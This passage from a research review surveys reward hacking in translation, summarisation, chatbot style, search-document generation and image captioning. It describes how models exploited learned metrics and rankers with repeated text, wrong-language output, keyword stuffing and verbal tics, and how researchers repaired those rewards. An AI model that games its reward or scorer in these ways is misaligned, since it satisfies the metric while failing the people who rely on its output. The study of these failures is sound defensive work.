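Yan and colleagues suggest two causes. The first is an imbalance in the training data. The English–German corpus contains many hotel reviews, with repeated sentences such as "The room was clean and comfortable", so a translation model trained on it easily produces such sentences. The researchers argue that BLEURT's own training data comes partly from the same kind of corpus and includes many artificially altered sentences, which may explain why it tolerates the hotel-review sentences. They did not test this by removing the reviews and retraining.

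The second cause is BARTScore's reliance on a language model's probabilities, which favour repetition. "Mallorca!" is very easy to predict after a dozen copies.

Running BARTScore in reverse, to score the reference given the translation, removes the reward for repetition but allows another kind of degenerate text. Yan and colleagues found that training on the reversed score produced "universal suffixes", strings that the model could add to a correct translation without lowering its score, so the metric did not discourage them.

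### Adding a likelihood loss or a second metric

The researchers tried two repairs on the English-to-German model. The first mixed minimum risk training with the ordinary likelihood loss, which raises the probability of each word in the reference translation:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{MRT}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}}$$

A model that always writes a hotel review assigns the reference a very low probability, which makes the second term large. With $\lambda$ at 0.4 or 0.6, scores rose on the metrics trained on human ratings and stayed about the same on the others.

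The second repair averaged out the fault by combining BLEURT with another metric. An unrelated review has few words that match the reference, so it scores poorly on BERTScore even when BLEURT rates it highly. Adding COMET also worked. To check whether the stock sentences had gone, the researchers calculated the entropy of the outputs,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of test sentences that received output $i$. If all 3,003 outputs are different, $H = \log_2 3003 = 11.55$. The model trained on BLEURT alone scored 6.58, which is the entropy of about 96 equally common sentences. Both combinations brought it back to 11.55.

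Entropy shows only that the outputs differ from one another. The evidence that they were good translations is weaker, because Yan and colleagues used automatic metrics and no human ratings. When the reward combined BLEURT and COMET, scores on COMET and UniTE rose by about 14.5%, but COMET was itself being optimised, and UniTE is built on the same pre-trained language model as COMET. The researchers found that metrics with a common base model tend to move together.

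### Wrong translations that outscored a correct one

BLEURT needs a reference translation for every training sentence. Quality estimation scores a translation against the source sentence alone, so developers can train on any text in the source language, but they lose the reference as a check on the output.

In *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback*, Zhiwei He, Wang and colleagues (2024) used quality-estimation models as rewards. In each round, the translation model wrote eight candidates for each of 1,024 sentences, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the candidate the scorer rated highest for each sentence. The scorer sometimes rated bad translations above good ones. For one Chinese sentence, a correct English translation, "The rule of drinking Red Label Whisky:", scored 2.84. A version that went on to invent five rules for responsible drinking scored 5.60, and a translation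 into German, the wrong language, scored 4.58.

Such errors were rare at first and sometimes surged late in training. A simple calculation shows how repeated selection can do this. Suppose that 0.1% of candidates are in the wrong language, that they always outscore correct ones, and that the translator learns to reproduce the selected translations exactly. After $k$ rounds, the share in the wrong language is

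$$1 - 0.999^{\,8^k}$$

which is 0.8% after one round, 6% after two, 40% after three and 98% after four. Real fine-tuning moves the model only part of the way each time, so the rise would take longer.

With one of the scorers, COMET-QE-DA, translation quality fell during training in three of the four settings. The worst case was NLLB-200, Meta's multilingual translation model, trained to translate between Ukrainian and both English and Czech. The table gives its average scores over the four directions. chrF is a metric with no learned part that counts character sequences shared with the reference translation.

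| NLLB-200 with 1.3 billion parameters | COMET | BLEURT | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on quality estimates | 71.2 | 59.4 | 39.5 |
| After training | 73.6 | 41.4 | 20.7 |
| After training with an exclusion rule | 79.3 | 65.9 | 49.8 |

COMET rose even as the translations got much worse, so anyone relying on it alone would have judged the failed run a modest success. The researchers read the outputs and found that many were in the wrong language. COMET probably fails to penalise this error for the same reasons as the closely related metric used in the reward.

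The exclusion rule in the last row gives a translation a reward of minus infinity if it is in the wrong language or its length is out of proportion to the source. Because each round keeps only the highest-scoring candidate, a translation that breaks the rule can become a training example only if every other candidate breaks it too. With the rule, BLEURT kept rising in the settings where quality had fallen, even in one where the reward went down. Professional translators judged the rule-trained version of another model, Llama 2, at least as good as the original in 92.5% of comparisons from English to Chinese and 87.3% in the other direction.

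Zhiwei He and colleagues set the rule's permitted range to cover the most frequent half of the length ratios in their parallel data, so it would also reject about half of those translations. It still misses errors, such as invented content, in translations that are of normal length and in the right language. NLLB-200's average BLEURT score on the English–German and English–Chinese pairs was 61.2 before training with UniTE as the reward, 61.0 after training without the rule and 60.5 after training with it. The researchers suspect that the model was exploiting errors the rule does not cover. They also warn that language detectors are unreliable for languages with very little text.

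### Rules in more recent training

Later work has extended this approach to repetition. In *PEGRL* (Shen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the generator first translates a sentence and then edits its own draft. The reward adds a quality-estimation score, COMETKiwi, to an overlap measure, either BLEU or a version of chrF. Any output that repeats excessively or exceeds the token limit gets a total reward of −1 instead. An edit that leaves a draft unchanged gets zero if the draft's estimated quality is below 0.95, which stops the model from earning reward by copying weak drafts.

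The resulting translations improved on XCOMET, a learned metric that was not part of the reward. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro also rated them above those of a rival training method. For English to Finnish, Gemini rated the new method's translation higher on 540 of 998 sentences and the rival's higher on 310. But Shen and colleagues compared complete training methods, so these results don't show how much the penalties contributed.

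Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) found in *Mending the Holes* that a strong recent metric still needed rules of this kind. They used MetricX-24, which ranked first among quality-estimation metrics in a 2024 competition and gives scores from −25 to 0, where 0 is best. For the Chinese translation of one English sentence about gymnastics, several plainly faulty outputs scored close to 0.

| Output | MetricX-24 score |
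|---|---|
| The Chinese translation followed by an invented clause | −2.05 |
| A translation into Korean | −2.36 |
| The Chinese translation written out twice | −2.91 |
| A paraphrase in English | −3.08 |

When researchers trained translation models on a learned metric's scores alone, the models exploited the metric's errors in some language directions and ended up repeating the source sentence. The metric gave those copies a perfect score.

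Their repair adds two checks. A language detector assigns the minimum reward of −25 to any output in the wrong language. For the rest, the reward is

$$r = r_{\text{MetricX}} + 20 \cdot \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

To obtain $P$ and $R$, a second model pairs source words with translated words that have similar meanings in context. $P$ is the number of pairs divided by the number of words in the translation, so it falls when the translator adds material, for example by writing the translation twice. $R$ is the number of pairs divided by the number of source words, so it falls when the translator leaves something out.

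The first repair created a new loophole. A source word copied into the translation matches itself perfectly, so the word-matching score rewarded translations that mixed languages. The language detector often missed these mixtures, so Liu and colleagues added another tool that finds and removes the foreign-language text before the other checks.

With all these parts in place, training raised the multilingual model LLaMAX3's average Gemini-judge score from 57.25 to 67.03 across more than 1,400 language directions, and its score on a BLEU-type overlap measure from 17.27 to 19.49. Neither measure was part of the reward. In evaluations with learned metrics, the researchers gave wrong-language outputs the minimum score themselves because the metrics did not reliably do so.

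### Blind spots in current metrics

Other tests confirm that some of the old faults persist. *MetricX-24* (2024) lists duplicated text, missing content and fluent but unrelated translations among the errors that learned metrics cannot reliably detect. In *Remedy-R* (2025), XCOMET gave 73.8% to empty translations and 82.0% to copies of the source. The paper's own metric, a language model that writes out its reasoning before scoring, put empty translations near zero and heavily penalised copies. It clearly improves on XCOMET for these fixed examples, but training a generator against it would be a harder test.

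The most recent comparison alters the reference instead of the translation. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, damaged reference translations in seven ways and measured whether a metric then gave the same machine translation a lower score, as it should. The score fell more often with the newest metrics than with older ones. The damaged reference produced the higher score in 7% of cases for MetricX-24 and 8% for XCOMET, compared with 15% for BERTScore.

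These metrics were again weak at detecting the wrong language. Swapping the reference for an unrelated sentence from the same document lowered the MetricX-24 score by 7.11 points on average, but swapping it for a translation into another language lowered it by only 0.78. The test does not measure how the metric treats a faulty output, but it points to a similar weakness. Liu and colleagues describe quality-estimation models as language-agnostic, in that they respond to a sentence's meaning and largely ignore its language. This is useful for comparing a source with its translation, but it also lets a translation model answer in the wrong language, such as Korean, with little penalty.

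Learned metrics can still be useful rewards. Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa (2026), in *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT*, trained NLLB-200 to translate from English into 13 languages. Their reward was the average of the COMETKiwi score and the similarity between embeddings of the source and the translation. Translations into all 13 languages improved on an overlap measure that was not part of the reward, by as much as 5 points for Traditional Chinese. The one suspected case of reward hacking, in Yoruba, was mild. The larger model's overlap score rose by 0.12 points while its COMET score fell by 0.006.

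Zhiwei He and colleagues had seen a model from the same NLLB-200 family collapse. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues used two scorers instead of one, included a KL penalty and trained only a small set of added weights. Any of these changes, or their choice of languages, could explain the different result.

### Garbled summaries and wedding parties

The problem was known outside translation well before these studies. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI trained models to summarise Reddit posts and deliberately overoptimised one of them against a reward model with 1.3 billion parameters. For a post by a 28-year-old who wanted to learn gymnastics, the summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". Next came a complaint about damage to his fitness, then a plea for change full of swearing and misspellings.

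The researchers published eight such summaries. Each has three question marks in a row, the phrase "negatively effecting", a misspelt "thoughtwise" and a closing "pls". The output had collapsed into a template with a few details from each post filled in, enough for a reader to tell that one summary is about a broken fridge and another about a roommate's rent. The samples show what an overoptimised model's text can look like, which the falling curves of Gao and colleagues could not.

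OpenAI accidentally overoptimised another model against a scorer for positive sentiment. The model then steered every story towards a wedding party, however the story began. The transition was usually plausible, but in at least one case the model inserted a section break and began an unrelated story about a wedding.

The scorer probably rated how happy a text was regardless of the prompt, and gave weddings higher scores than other happy events, so a wedding was the best-scoring ending for every story. BLEURT scored the hotel review highly despite a reference that should have ruled it out, whereas the sentiment score did not reward relevance at all.

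Nobody appears to have published counts for the wedding stories. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers usually pass on accounts of unexpected AI behaviour informally, and collects 26 of them to put them on record. Cases like the wedding parties usefully illustrate the problem but can't show how common it is.

### The spread of "goblin"

A company looking for obvious collapses may overlook a smaller distortion. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its chatbots developed a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose 175% and "gremlin" 52%. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had noticed the creatures asked to include them in a check of verbal tics. The increase did not seem alarming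 at the time.

The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found it concentrated in ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions called for playful language. This personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

The instructions explained some of this, but OpenAI suspected that training had amplified it. The company compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets audited, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to be higher for the outputs with those words. This figure counts datasets, so it doesn't show what share of individual responses benefited or by how much.

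The comparison also doesn't show whether the word itself raised the reward. Playful answers may be more likely to mention goblins, and the higher reward could have been for the playfulness. Replacing "goblin" with a neutral word in the same answer and scoring both versions would separate the two effects. The distinction makes little difference to the generator, because training reinforces everything in a highly rewarded answer, including words that didn't affect the reward.

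A small reward advantage can have a visible effect. Under the KL-penalised objective, an advantage of about $\beta$, or 0.1 points when $\beta$ is 0.1, is enough to produce a 175% rise (a factor of 2.75). OpenAI has not published the objective it used, so this calculation only illustrates the scale.

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without them. Both conditions use the same network weights, so a change that makes goblins more likely in one can make them more likely in the other.

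Verbal tics can also spread through reused outputs, because developers often fine-tune a model on example answers written by an earlier one. The new model learns the habit by imitation, without the original reward. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate. OpenAI did not measure how much the original reward and the reused outputs each contributed.

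OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of creatures fell in GPT-5.4. It also removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered out training data containing the creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality. In Codex, its coding tool, OpenAI added an instruction to avoid the words. This suppresses the habit without removing it from the weights, and OpenAI's account includes no results for a model trained entirely after the repair.

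The goblin habit is a mild form of the problem because the answers remained fluent, grammatical and relevant to the question. They do not count as degenerate text, and a single mention of a goblin may even be charming. OpenAI noted that the habit did not show up as a failing evaluation or a sudden jump in a training metric.

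## Writing for a search ranker

A website's owner can see where a search engine ranks a page, but usually not the score behind the ranking. Mordo, Dekel and colleagues (2025) showed in *RLRF* (reinforcement learning from ranker feedback) that the order alone is enough to train a generator. They used a simulation in which several language models edit documents for the same query over many rounds, each trying to rank first.

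### From rankings to preference pairs

In the simpler version of the procedure, the generator produces its training data alone:

1. The generator writes a document of about 150 words for a query.
2. It edits the document five times, at a temperature of 0.8 so that the versions differ.
3. The ranker orders the five versions.
4. The top version becomes the chosen response of a preference pair and the bottom version becomes the rejected one. The other three play no part.
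5. The researchers train the generator on the pairs with a weighted variant of the DPO loss.

In the competitive version, five copies of the generator edit their documents over 30 rounds, and each copy's prompt includes earlier rankings. The top and bottom documents from one early round form the pair. The generator can therefore learn both what the ranker scores highly and how to respond to rivals.

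The 500 queries came from a standard web search collection. The researchers used 450 for training and 50 for testing, with one pair per query, which gave them a small training set of 450 pairs. Three of their four rankers, Contriever and two versions of E5, compute the cosine between embeddings of the query and the document. The fourth, BM25, counts the words that the query and document share and gives rare words more weight.

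No step checks whether a version is readable, so a degenerate version becomes the rejected response only if the ranker puts it last. If 2% of versions contain a loop, about 9.6% of the groups of five (43 of the 450) include at least one. Those 43 pairs train the generator to avoid loops if the ranker always puts them last, but to produce them if it always puts them first. If the ranker puts loops in the middle, hardly any pair contains one and the generator learns nothing about them. A rule that labels every loop as rejected, whatever its rank, would remove this dependence on the ranker.

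### Gains in rank

The main measure is the win rate, the share of rounds in which a model's document ranks first. With five competitors, chance would give 20%. The table shows results against untrained rivals built on different language models, with the unsupervised version of E5 as the ranker.

| Trained model | Training data | Win rate | Best untrained rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Written alone | 29% | 20% |
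| Mistral | Competition | 60% | 11% |
| Gemma | Competition | 34% | 19% |
| Qwen | Competition | 33% | 18% |
| Llama | Competition | 24% | 24% |

Mistral was the weakest of the four models before training, so 60% is a large gain, but it is also the best of several results. Training gave Llama no advantage over its best rival. The trained Mistral won 72% to 74% of rounds against a single untrained copy of itself, depending on the temperature.

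The advantage partly carried over to rankers that the generator had not trained against. A Mistral model trained on Contriever's rankings won 50% of rounds under unsupervised E5, 44% under supervised E5 and 58% under BM25, while its best rivals won 12% to 17%. The model trained on unsupervised E5 won only 27% to 29% under the other three rankers, and its lead under Contriever was not statistically significant.

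Success under a second ranker makes it less likely that the generator had only exploited a quirk of the first. However, two rankers can overrate the same text, just as two reward models can. BM25 scores documents only on matching words, so a 58% win rate under BM25 suggests that the model had learned to use the query's words more often. This could make a document more relevant or just more repetitive, and the study did not count repeated words.

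### Checks on the text

Mordo and colleagues checked how faithful the edited documents were to the originals, how similar the documents were to each other, and whether people found them relevant. They did not measure fluency, repetition or overall writing quality.

The faithfulness measure comes from an earlier study by some of the same researchers, Bardas, Mordo and colleagues (2025), in *White Hat Search Engine Optimization using Large Language Models*. A separate model estimates whether the original document supports each sentence of the edited one. If $R(a,b)$ is the share of sentences in document $a$ that document $b$ supports, the score is

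$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{R(d_{\text{edited}},\, d_{\text{original}})}{R(d_{\text{original}},\, d_{\text{original}})}$$

The denominator corrects for the model's mistakes, since the model does not always accept a document's own sentences. The score detects invented content but not repetition. A text that copies one supported sentence ten times has a numerator of 1, the highest possible value.

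Three crowd workers judged each document, and its grade was the number who found it relevant. In the first round, the trained Mistral's documents averaged 2.73 and an untrained model's averaged 1.83, so the ranker and the human judges agreed. By round 30 of the competition against untrained copies of Mistral, the trained model's documents averaged 2.23 and the untrained copy's averaged 2.30. The trained model still won 72% of games in that round, while the untrained copy whose documents the workers judged won 14%.

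The advantage in rank had therefore outlasted the advantage in judged relevance, as one would expect if the generator were exploiting the ranker. This evidence is suggestive at best, because a yes-or-no judgement can miss real differences between two relevant documents, there were only 50 test queries, and the workers agreed least in this competition, with a kappa of 0.54.

### Rank and faithfulness

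Bardas and colleagues had used GPT-4o to edit documents without training it. They tried 192 prompts that included examples of past rankings and reported the two best. The "pairwise" prompt shows pairs of documents and which of them ranked higher, while the "listwise" prompt shows whole ranked lists. They first tested the edits on past competitions in which students had written documents to rank highly, then ran a new competition against students.

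The rank change in the table is the number of places gained, divided by the largest change possible from the document's starting position. LambdaMART is an older learned ranker that uses hand-designed features.

| Competition | Prompt | Rank change | Faithfulness | Students' faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past, LambdaMART | Pairwise | +0.345 | 0.570 | 0.727 |
| Past, LambdaMART | Listwise | +0.315 | 0.616 | 0.727 |
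| Past, E5 | Pairwise | +0.241 | 0.623 | 0.788 |
| Past, E5 | Listwise | +0.341 | 0.711 | 0.788 |
| New, E5 | Pairwise | +0.098 | 0.839 | 0.821 |
| New, E5 | Listwise | +0.050 | 0.875 | 0.865 |

In the past competitions, GPT-4o's documents gained rank but kept less of the original content than the students' did. But larger rank gains did not always come with lower faithfulness. Under E5, the listwise prompt gained more rank than the pairwise one and was more faithful. An older method that replaces a single sentence gained 0.309 under LambdaMART, almost as much as the listwise prompt, with a faithfulness of 0.786. In the new competition, GPT-4o was slightly more faithful than the students and gained more rank, though its gains were smaller than in the past competitions.

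Training on a ranker did not reduce faithfulness either. In a similar one-round test, RLRF training raised Mistral's result from −0.363 to +0.266 and its faithfulness from 0.350 to 0.408. Both faithfulness scores are far below the students' 0.788, probably because the model is small, not because of the training. A Gemma model with 27 billion parameters and no RLRF training gained 0.296 with a faithfulness of 0.936.

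For the new competition, Bardas and colleagues also had five crowd workers judge whether each document was valid, as opposed to keyword-stuffed or useless, a judgement that RLRF lacks. A majority accepted 91% of the documents from the listwise prompt, compared with 73% of those by the students in the same games. For the pairwise prompt, the figures were 82% and 93%. With 15 queries and three rounds, each GPT-4o figure probably rests on about 45 documents, so the prompts differ by about four documents. The test still shows that a ranking study can measure text quality at modest cost.

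### Keyword-stuffed passages

Whether a generator trained this way would drift into repetition depends on how rankers score repetitive text. *From Association to Causation* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a small set of documents on eight themes, five in Chinese and three in English. Each theme had one document that answered the query, two that repeated the query's keywords without answering it, and some related and unrelated documents.

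| Scorer | Mean rank of the answer | Mean rank of the stuffed documents |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | 2.88 | 2.00 |
| Trained reranker | 2.63 | 2.06 |

The reranker, bge-reranker-v2-m3, processes the query and document together, which usually gives a more accurate score than comparing separate embeddings. It barely helped here. The answer did not rank first for any theme under either scorer, and the whole improvement came from one theme, where the answer moved from fourth place to second.

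Eight themes are too few to estimate how often this happens, and the researchers wrote the documents to reproduce the failure. They present the test as a demonstration of the mechanism. On three public search benchmarks, the same reranker outperformed the other methods they compared.

Their remedy shows why the fault is hard to remove. It ignores the keywords that a document shares with the query, along with close synonyms, and scores only the rest of the document. This brought the answer's mean rank to 1.25 on the eight themes, but on SciFact, a benchmark of scientific claims, it cut a standard measure of ranking quality from 0.642 to 0.157. Relevant documents usually contain the query's words, so a scorer that ignores those words loses most of its evidence.

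*Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) found a similar weakness in a larger experiment. Eight retrieval models each scored two passages for each of 250 queries. One passage contained the answer, surrounded by eight unrelated sentences. The other named the query's subject twice, then mentioned it again in a sentence that didn't answer the query. The best model scored the passage with the answer higher for 8% of the queries. Contriever, one of the rankers used in RLRF, did so for 0.4%, or one query.

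Repetition was only part of the reason, since the passage without the answer was also shorter and mentioned the subject earlier. In separate tests, Fayyaz and colleagues found that extra mentions of the subject raised the scores, but brevity and early position had larger effects. A long loop might therefore score badly with these models, while a short, repetitive passage scores well.

Language models that judge relevance have made the same kind of mistake. *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (2025) tested GPT-4, now an old model, on passages of random words with the query inserted. With a basic prompt, GPT-4 rated about 26% of these passages "perfectly relevant".

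### Generators that write queries

Training on ranker scores has worked well for a different task, writing the search queries that a given document should answer. Developers use these queries to train retrieval models, or add them to documents so that more searches find the documents.

In *Aligning Web Query Generation with Ranking Objectives via Direct Preference Optimization*, Coelho, Martins and colleagues (2025) had a generator write five queries for each of 100,000 web pages. They scored the queries with bge-reranker-v2-m3, the reranker that the keyword-stuffed documents later fooled. For each page, they randomly picked two queries with different scores and used the higher-scoring one as the chosen response for DPO.

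They then generated 250,000 queries with the original model and 250,000 with the trained one. They kept only queries for which a separate retrieval model ranked the source page in the top 100 results. Of the original model's queries, 62% passed this filter, compared with 92% of the trained model's.

In the more important test, which did not involve the reranker, the researchers trained one retrieval model on each set of queries and evaluated both on MS MARCO, a standard search benchmark with its own relevance labels. They scored each model by mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 for a correct document in first place, 1/2 for second place and so on. The score rose from 0.164 to 0.263 with the trained model's queries. Some of the gain may have come from having more queries to train on, because about 75,000 more of the trained model's queries passed the filter.

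The queries also shifted towards bare keywords. A full question about how to adjust the idle speed of a 2003 Toyota Tacoma with a 2.4-litre engine became "Adjusting idle on 2003 Toyota Tacoma". This style resembles the text that rankers overrate, but people often search this way, so the change did no evident harm. However, the shorter query omitted the engine size, and Coelho and colleagues did not measure whether the queries had become less varied.

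In *Query Generation with Direct Preference Optimization for Document Expansion in E-commerce Search* (2026), Li, Liu and colleagues at Walmart did measure something close to variety. They trained a generator to write queries for products. A relevance model trained on human judgements sorted the queries into exact matches, substitutes and irrelevant ones, and each preference pair consisted of an exact match and an irrelevant query. RLRF, by contrast, always pairs the best and worst of five versions, even if all five are good or all five are bad.

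| Method | Irrelevant queries, compared with the original generator | New words per product |
|---|---|---|
| Original generator | – | 6.0 |
| Original generator and relevance filter | −15% | 5.8 |
| DPO | −50% | 5.0 |
| DPO and relevance filter | −64% | 4.9 |

Human annotators judged the relevance of the queries for 1,000 products. The last column counts words or word pieces that are not in the product title, because only these can help a search find products it would otherwise miss. Li and colleagues call this number relatively stable and conclude that the queries are no less diverse. But it fell by about a sixth, though some of the lost words were probably irrelevant ones that the training was meant to remove. The count also doesn't show whether different products receive the same new words, so it could miss a stock query repeated across products.

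A second round of DPO brought almost no further gain, which the researchers attribute to overfitting. Irrelevant queries were down 50.4%, compared with 49.9% after the first round. They also cite earlier work by others in which reinforcement learning for query generation produced less varied queries and made retrieval worse.

### Why the queries did not degenerate

A query of a few words has little room for a loop. Li and colleagues also prevented loops directly by using a decoding method that does not let any two-token sequence occur twice in a query, so their results can't show whether DPO made the generator more inclined to repeat itself.

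Filtering helped, but the table shows that it was not the main cause of the improvement. On its own, the filter removed far fewer irrelevant queries than DPO did. It also uses the same relevance model that labelled the training pairs, so it can't catch a bad query that this model overrates.

Tests that did not rely on the training scorer provide the best evidence that the queries were useful. Coelho and colleagues used the MS MARCO benchmark. At Walmart, human ratings of the products that searches returned improved by just under 1%. In a two-week trial with customers, the share of search sessions in which someone added a product to the basket rose by 0.36%. The trial compared the old generator with the complete new system, so it does not separate the effects of DPO and the filter.

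The tasks also differ. A query only has to retrieve the right document, which is close to what a ranker measures, but a document also has to inform its reader, which a ranker measures only indirectly.

A better reward can narrow that gap. Uzan, Polonsky and colleagues (2026), in *Document Optimization for Black-Box Retrieval via Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to rewrite documents for a company's or researcher's own search index. For each document, they had a set $Q^+$ of queries it should match and a set $Q^-$ of queries it should not. The reward for a rewrite is

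$$r = \frac{1}{|Q^+|}\sum_{q \in Q^+} \Delta(q) \;+\; \frac{1}{|Q^-|}\sum_{q \in Q^-} \Delta(q)$$

where $\Delta(q)$ is the change in the quality of the top five results for query $q$ when the rewrite replaces the previous version. Quality here depends on labels for which documents are relevant, so the ranker's opinion of the rewrite does not count by itself. If a document stuffed with popular keywords pushes better results down for unrelated queries, the second term falls. This discourages universal outputs, although a document that rises without displacing a relevant one costs nothing.

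In a code search test, the full reward raised average quality from 75.1 to 77.3 on a 100-point scale, compared with 76.0 without the second term. On one of the code collections, the trained model's rewrites averaged 346 tokens and the untrained model's 382, so the training did not simply add text. Rewrites optimised for one family of embedding models sometimes lowered results with another, which suggests that they were partly fitted to the scorer. The documents became easier to find, but Uzan and colleagues report no measure of fluency or faithfulness that would show whether they remained good to read.

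## Training the scorer on degenerate captions

Training on examples labelled as bad can teach a scorer to reject degenerate text, as it taught Zhao and colleagues' judge to reject empty answers. The harder test is whether a generator trained against the repaired scorer stops producing such text. Image captioning offers the clearest evidence, because researchers have measured captioning models before reward training, after that training made their captions degenerate, and after the scorer was repaired.

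### Why CLIP ignores grammar

CLIP has one network that turns images into vectors and another that does the same for text. OpenAI trained both on 400 million image–text pairs from the web. Each training step takes a batch of $N$ images $v_i$ with their texts $t_i$ and lowers the loss

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{\,s(v_i,t_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{\,s(v_i,t_j)/\tau}}$$

where $s$ is the cosine similarity and $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity. The loss falls as each image becomes more similar to its own text than to the others in the batch. A second term does the same for each text against all the images.

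The other texts in a training batch describe other images, so the objects they mention are usually enough to rule them out. A batch almost never contains a garbled version of the right text, so training rarely requires CLIP to tell good grammar from bad. Its score therefore depends mainly on which objects a caption names.

Cho, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward*, used the score as a reward in the form

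$$\text{CLIP-S} = 2.5 \times \max(\cos(\text{image},\text{caption}),\, 0)$$

The captioning model first learned to imitate the human captions in COCO, a standard collection of photographs. It then wrote two captions per image, one by greedy decoding and one by beam search, which develops several candidates at once and returns the most probable. Training raised the probability of the beam-search caption if its CLIP-S was higher than the greedy caption's, and lowered it if its CLIP-S was lower. No penalty kept the model near its starting point.

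The aim was to get more detailed captions than training by imitation produces. One test of detail was whether a CLIP model could find the right photograph from the caption alone. The table also includes CIDEr, which has no learned part. It measures a caption's overlap with human captions of the same image, giving more weight to rarer phrases, and its scores can exceed 100.

| Training | CLIP-S | CIDEr | Right photograph ranked first |
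|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.758 | 110.3 | 21.8% |
| CIDEr reward | 0.759 | 124.9 | 20.9% |
| CLIP-S reward | 0.860 | 11.2 | 42.5% |
| CLIP-S and CIDEr | 0.772 | 124.6 | 24.4% |
| CLIP-S and a grammar score | 0.793 | 71.0 | 35.8% |

With CLIP-S as the only reward, similarity rose from 0.758 to 0.860 and CIDEr fell from 110.3 to 11.2. One caption began "black black dog with macaroni and macaroni plate with pasta and pasta". The retrieval score nearly doubled and exceeded the 29.5% for human captions, but it is computed by another CLIP model, which is probably insensitive to grammar, as the reward is.

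All seven example captions that Cho and colleagues print also end with some mixture of words such as "motion", "stance" and "position". The captions for an elephant and for a man cycling past a train both end in "motion stance ear stance". These endings resemble the universal suffixes that Yan and colleagues found in translation.

### Artificial bad captions

To repair the scorer, Cho and colleagues corrupted human-written captions and trained CLIP's text network to detect the corruption. For each caption, a short program randomly picked one of five operations: repeating a run of up to three words, deleting a run of up to three words, inserting random words, replacing words with random ones, or shuffling the whole caption.

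A small added network, the grammar head, took CLIP's vector for a caption and estimated the probability $g$ that the caption was undamaged. The researchers trained it together with the text network, using human captions as good examples and damaged ones as bad, and kept the original CLIP loss so that the vectors would still match the images. The new reward was

$$R = 2 \times \text{CLIP-S} + g$$

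Broken captions gain reward from CLIP-S but lose it on grammar. They averaged 0.067 more CLIP-S than the repaired model's captions, which adds about 0.13 to this reward, so their total reward is lower if their grammar score is lower by more than that.

The repaired reward brought CIDEr back to 71.0, recovering about 60% of the loss. CLIP-S fell to 0.793, leaving only a third of the original gain. Some of the remaining CIDEr loss may come from the model describing details that the human captions lack. For a street scene with cyclists, for example, the model mentioned a blue sign that none of the five human captions included.

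Ten people compared captions for 50 images. Overall, they preferred the repaired model's captions to the CIDEr-trained model's by 51.0% to 30.8%, with the rest tied. Against the imitation-only model, the result was 49.0% to 41.8%. Cho and colleagues describe both as strong preferences, but chance could plausibly explain the second difference even if all 500 judgements were independent. The judges assessed content, such as objects and backgrounds, but were not asked separately about grammar. They did not see the collapsed model's captions.

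### Negatives from captioning models

Random damage may not resemble the text that optimisation finds. Moratelli, Cornia and colleagues (2024), in *Fluent and Accurate Image Captioning with a Self-Trained Reward Model*, therefore took their bad examples from captioning models that had already been through CLIP-based reward training. Their method, Self-Cap, has three steps:

1. Train two captioning models, one on a reward based on CLIP-S and one on a reward based on PAC-S, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on cleaner data. Have each write a caption for every training image.
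2. Fine-tune CLIP on batches of $N$ images and $3N$ captions, of which $N$ are human and $2N$ come from the two models. Each image has to match its own human caption and none of the others.
3. Train a new captioning model with the fine-tuned CLIP as its reward.

Unlike ordinary CLIP training, the second step requires CLIP to use differences in wording and grammar to tell captions apart, because an image's two machine-written captions mention much the same things as its human caption.

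The researchers measured repetition by the average number of repeated $n$-word sequences in a caption, which they call Rep-n. The name usually refers to a percentage, but here it is a count. Even a good caption has a Rep-1 above zero because it uses words like "a" more than once.

With the RN50 image encoder, Rep-1 was 1.52 before reward training, 11.76 after training on CLIP-S, and 2.71 with Self-Cap, which removed nearly 90% of the added repetition. Self-Cap also cut repeated two-word sequences from 5.17 to 0.50 per caption, still more than four times the 0.11 before reward training. CIDEr fell from 109.8 to 3.1 after training on CLIP-S and was 72.0 with Self-Cap. CLIP-S rose from 0.743 to 0.804 and was 0.780 with Self-Cap, which kept about 60% of the gain in similarity. All the evidence comes from automatic measures and sample captions, with no human ratings.

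Moratelli and colleagues also tried different bad examples, this time with a stronger image encoder, ViT-B/32. The artificial ones imitated known faults by repeating, removing, swapping or replacing words in human captions.

| Bad examples used to retrain CLIP | CIDEr | CLIP-S |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 41.2 | 0.812 |
| From the CLIP-S model | 57.3 | 0.808 |
| From the PAC-S model | 78.9 | 0.803 |
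| From both models | 81.4 | 0.800 |
| Artificial and from the PAC-S model | 70.0 | 0.798 |
| Artificial and from both models | 60.4 | 0.802 |

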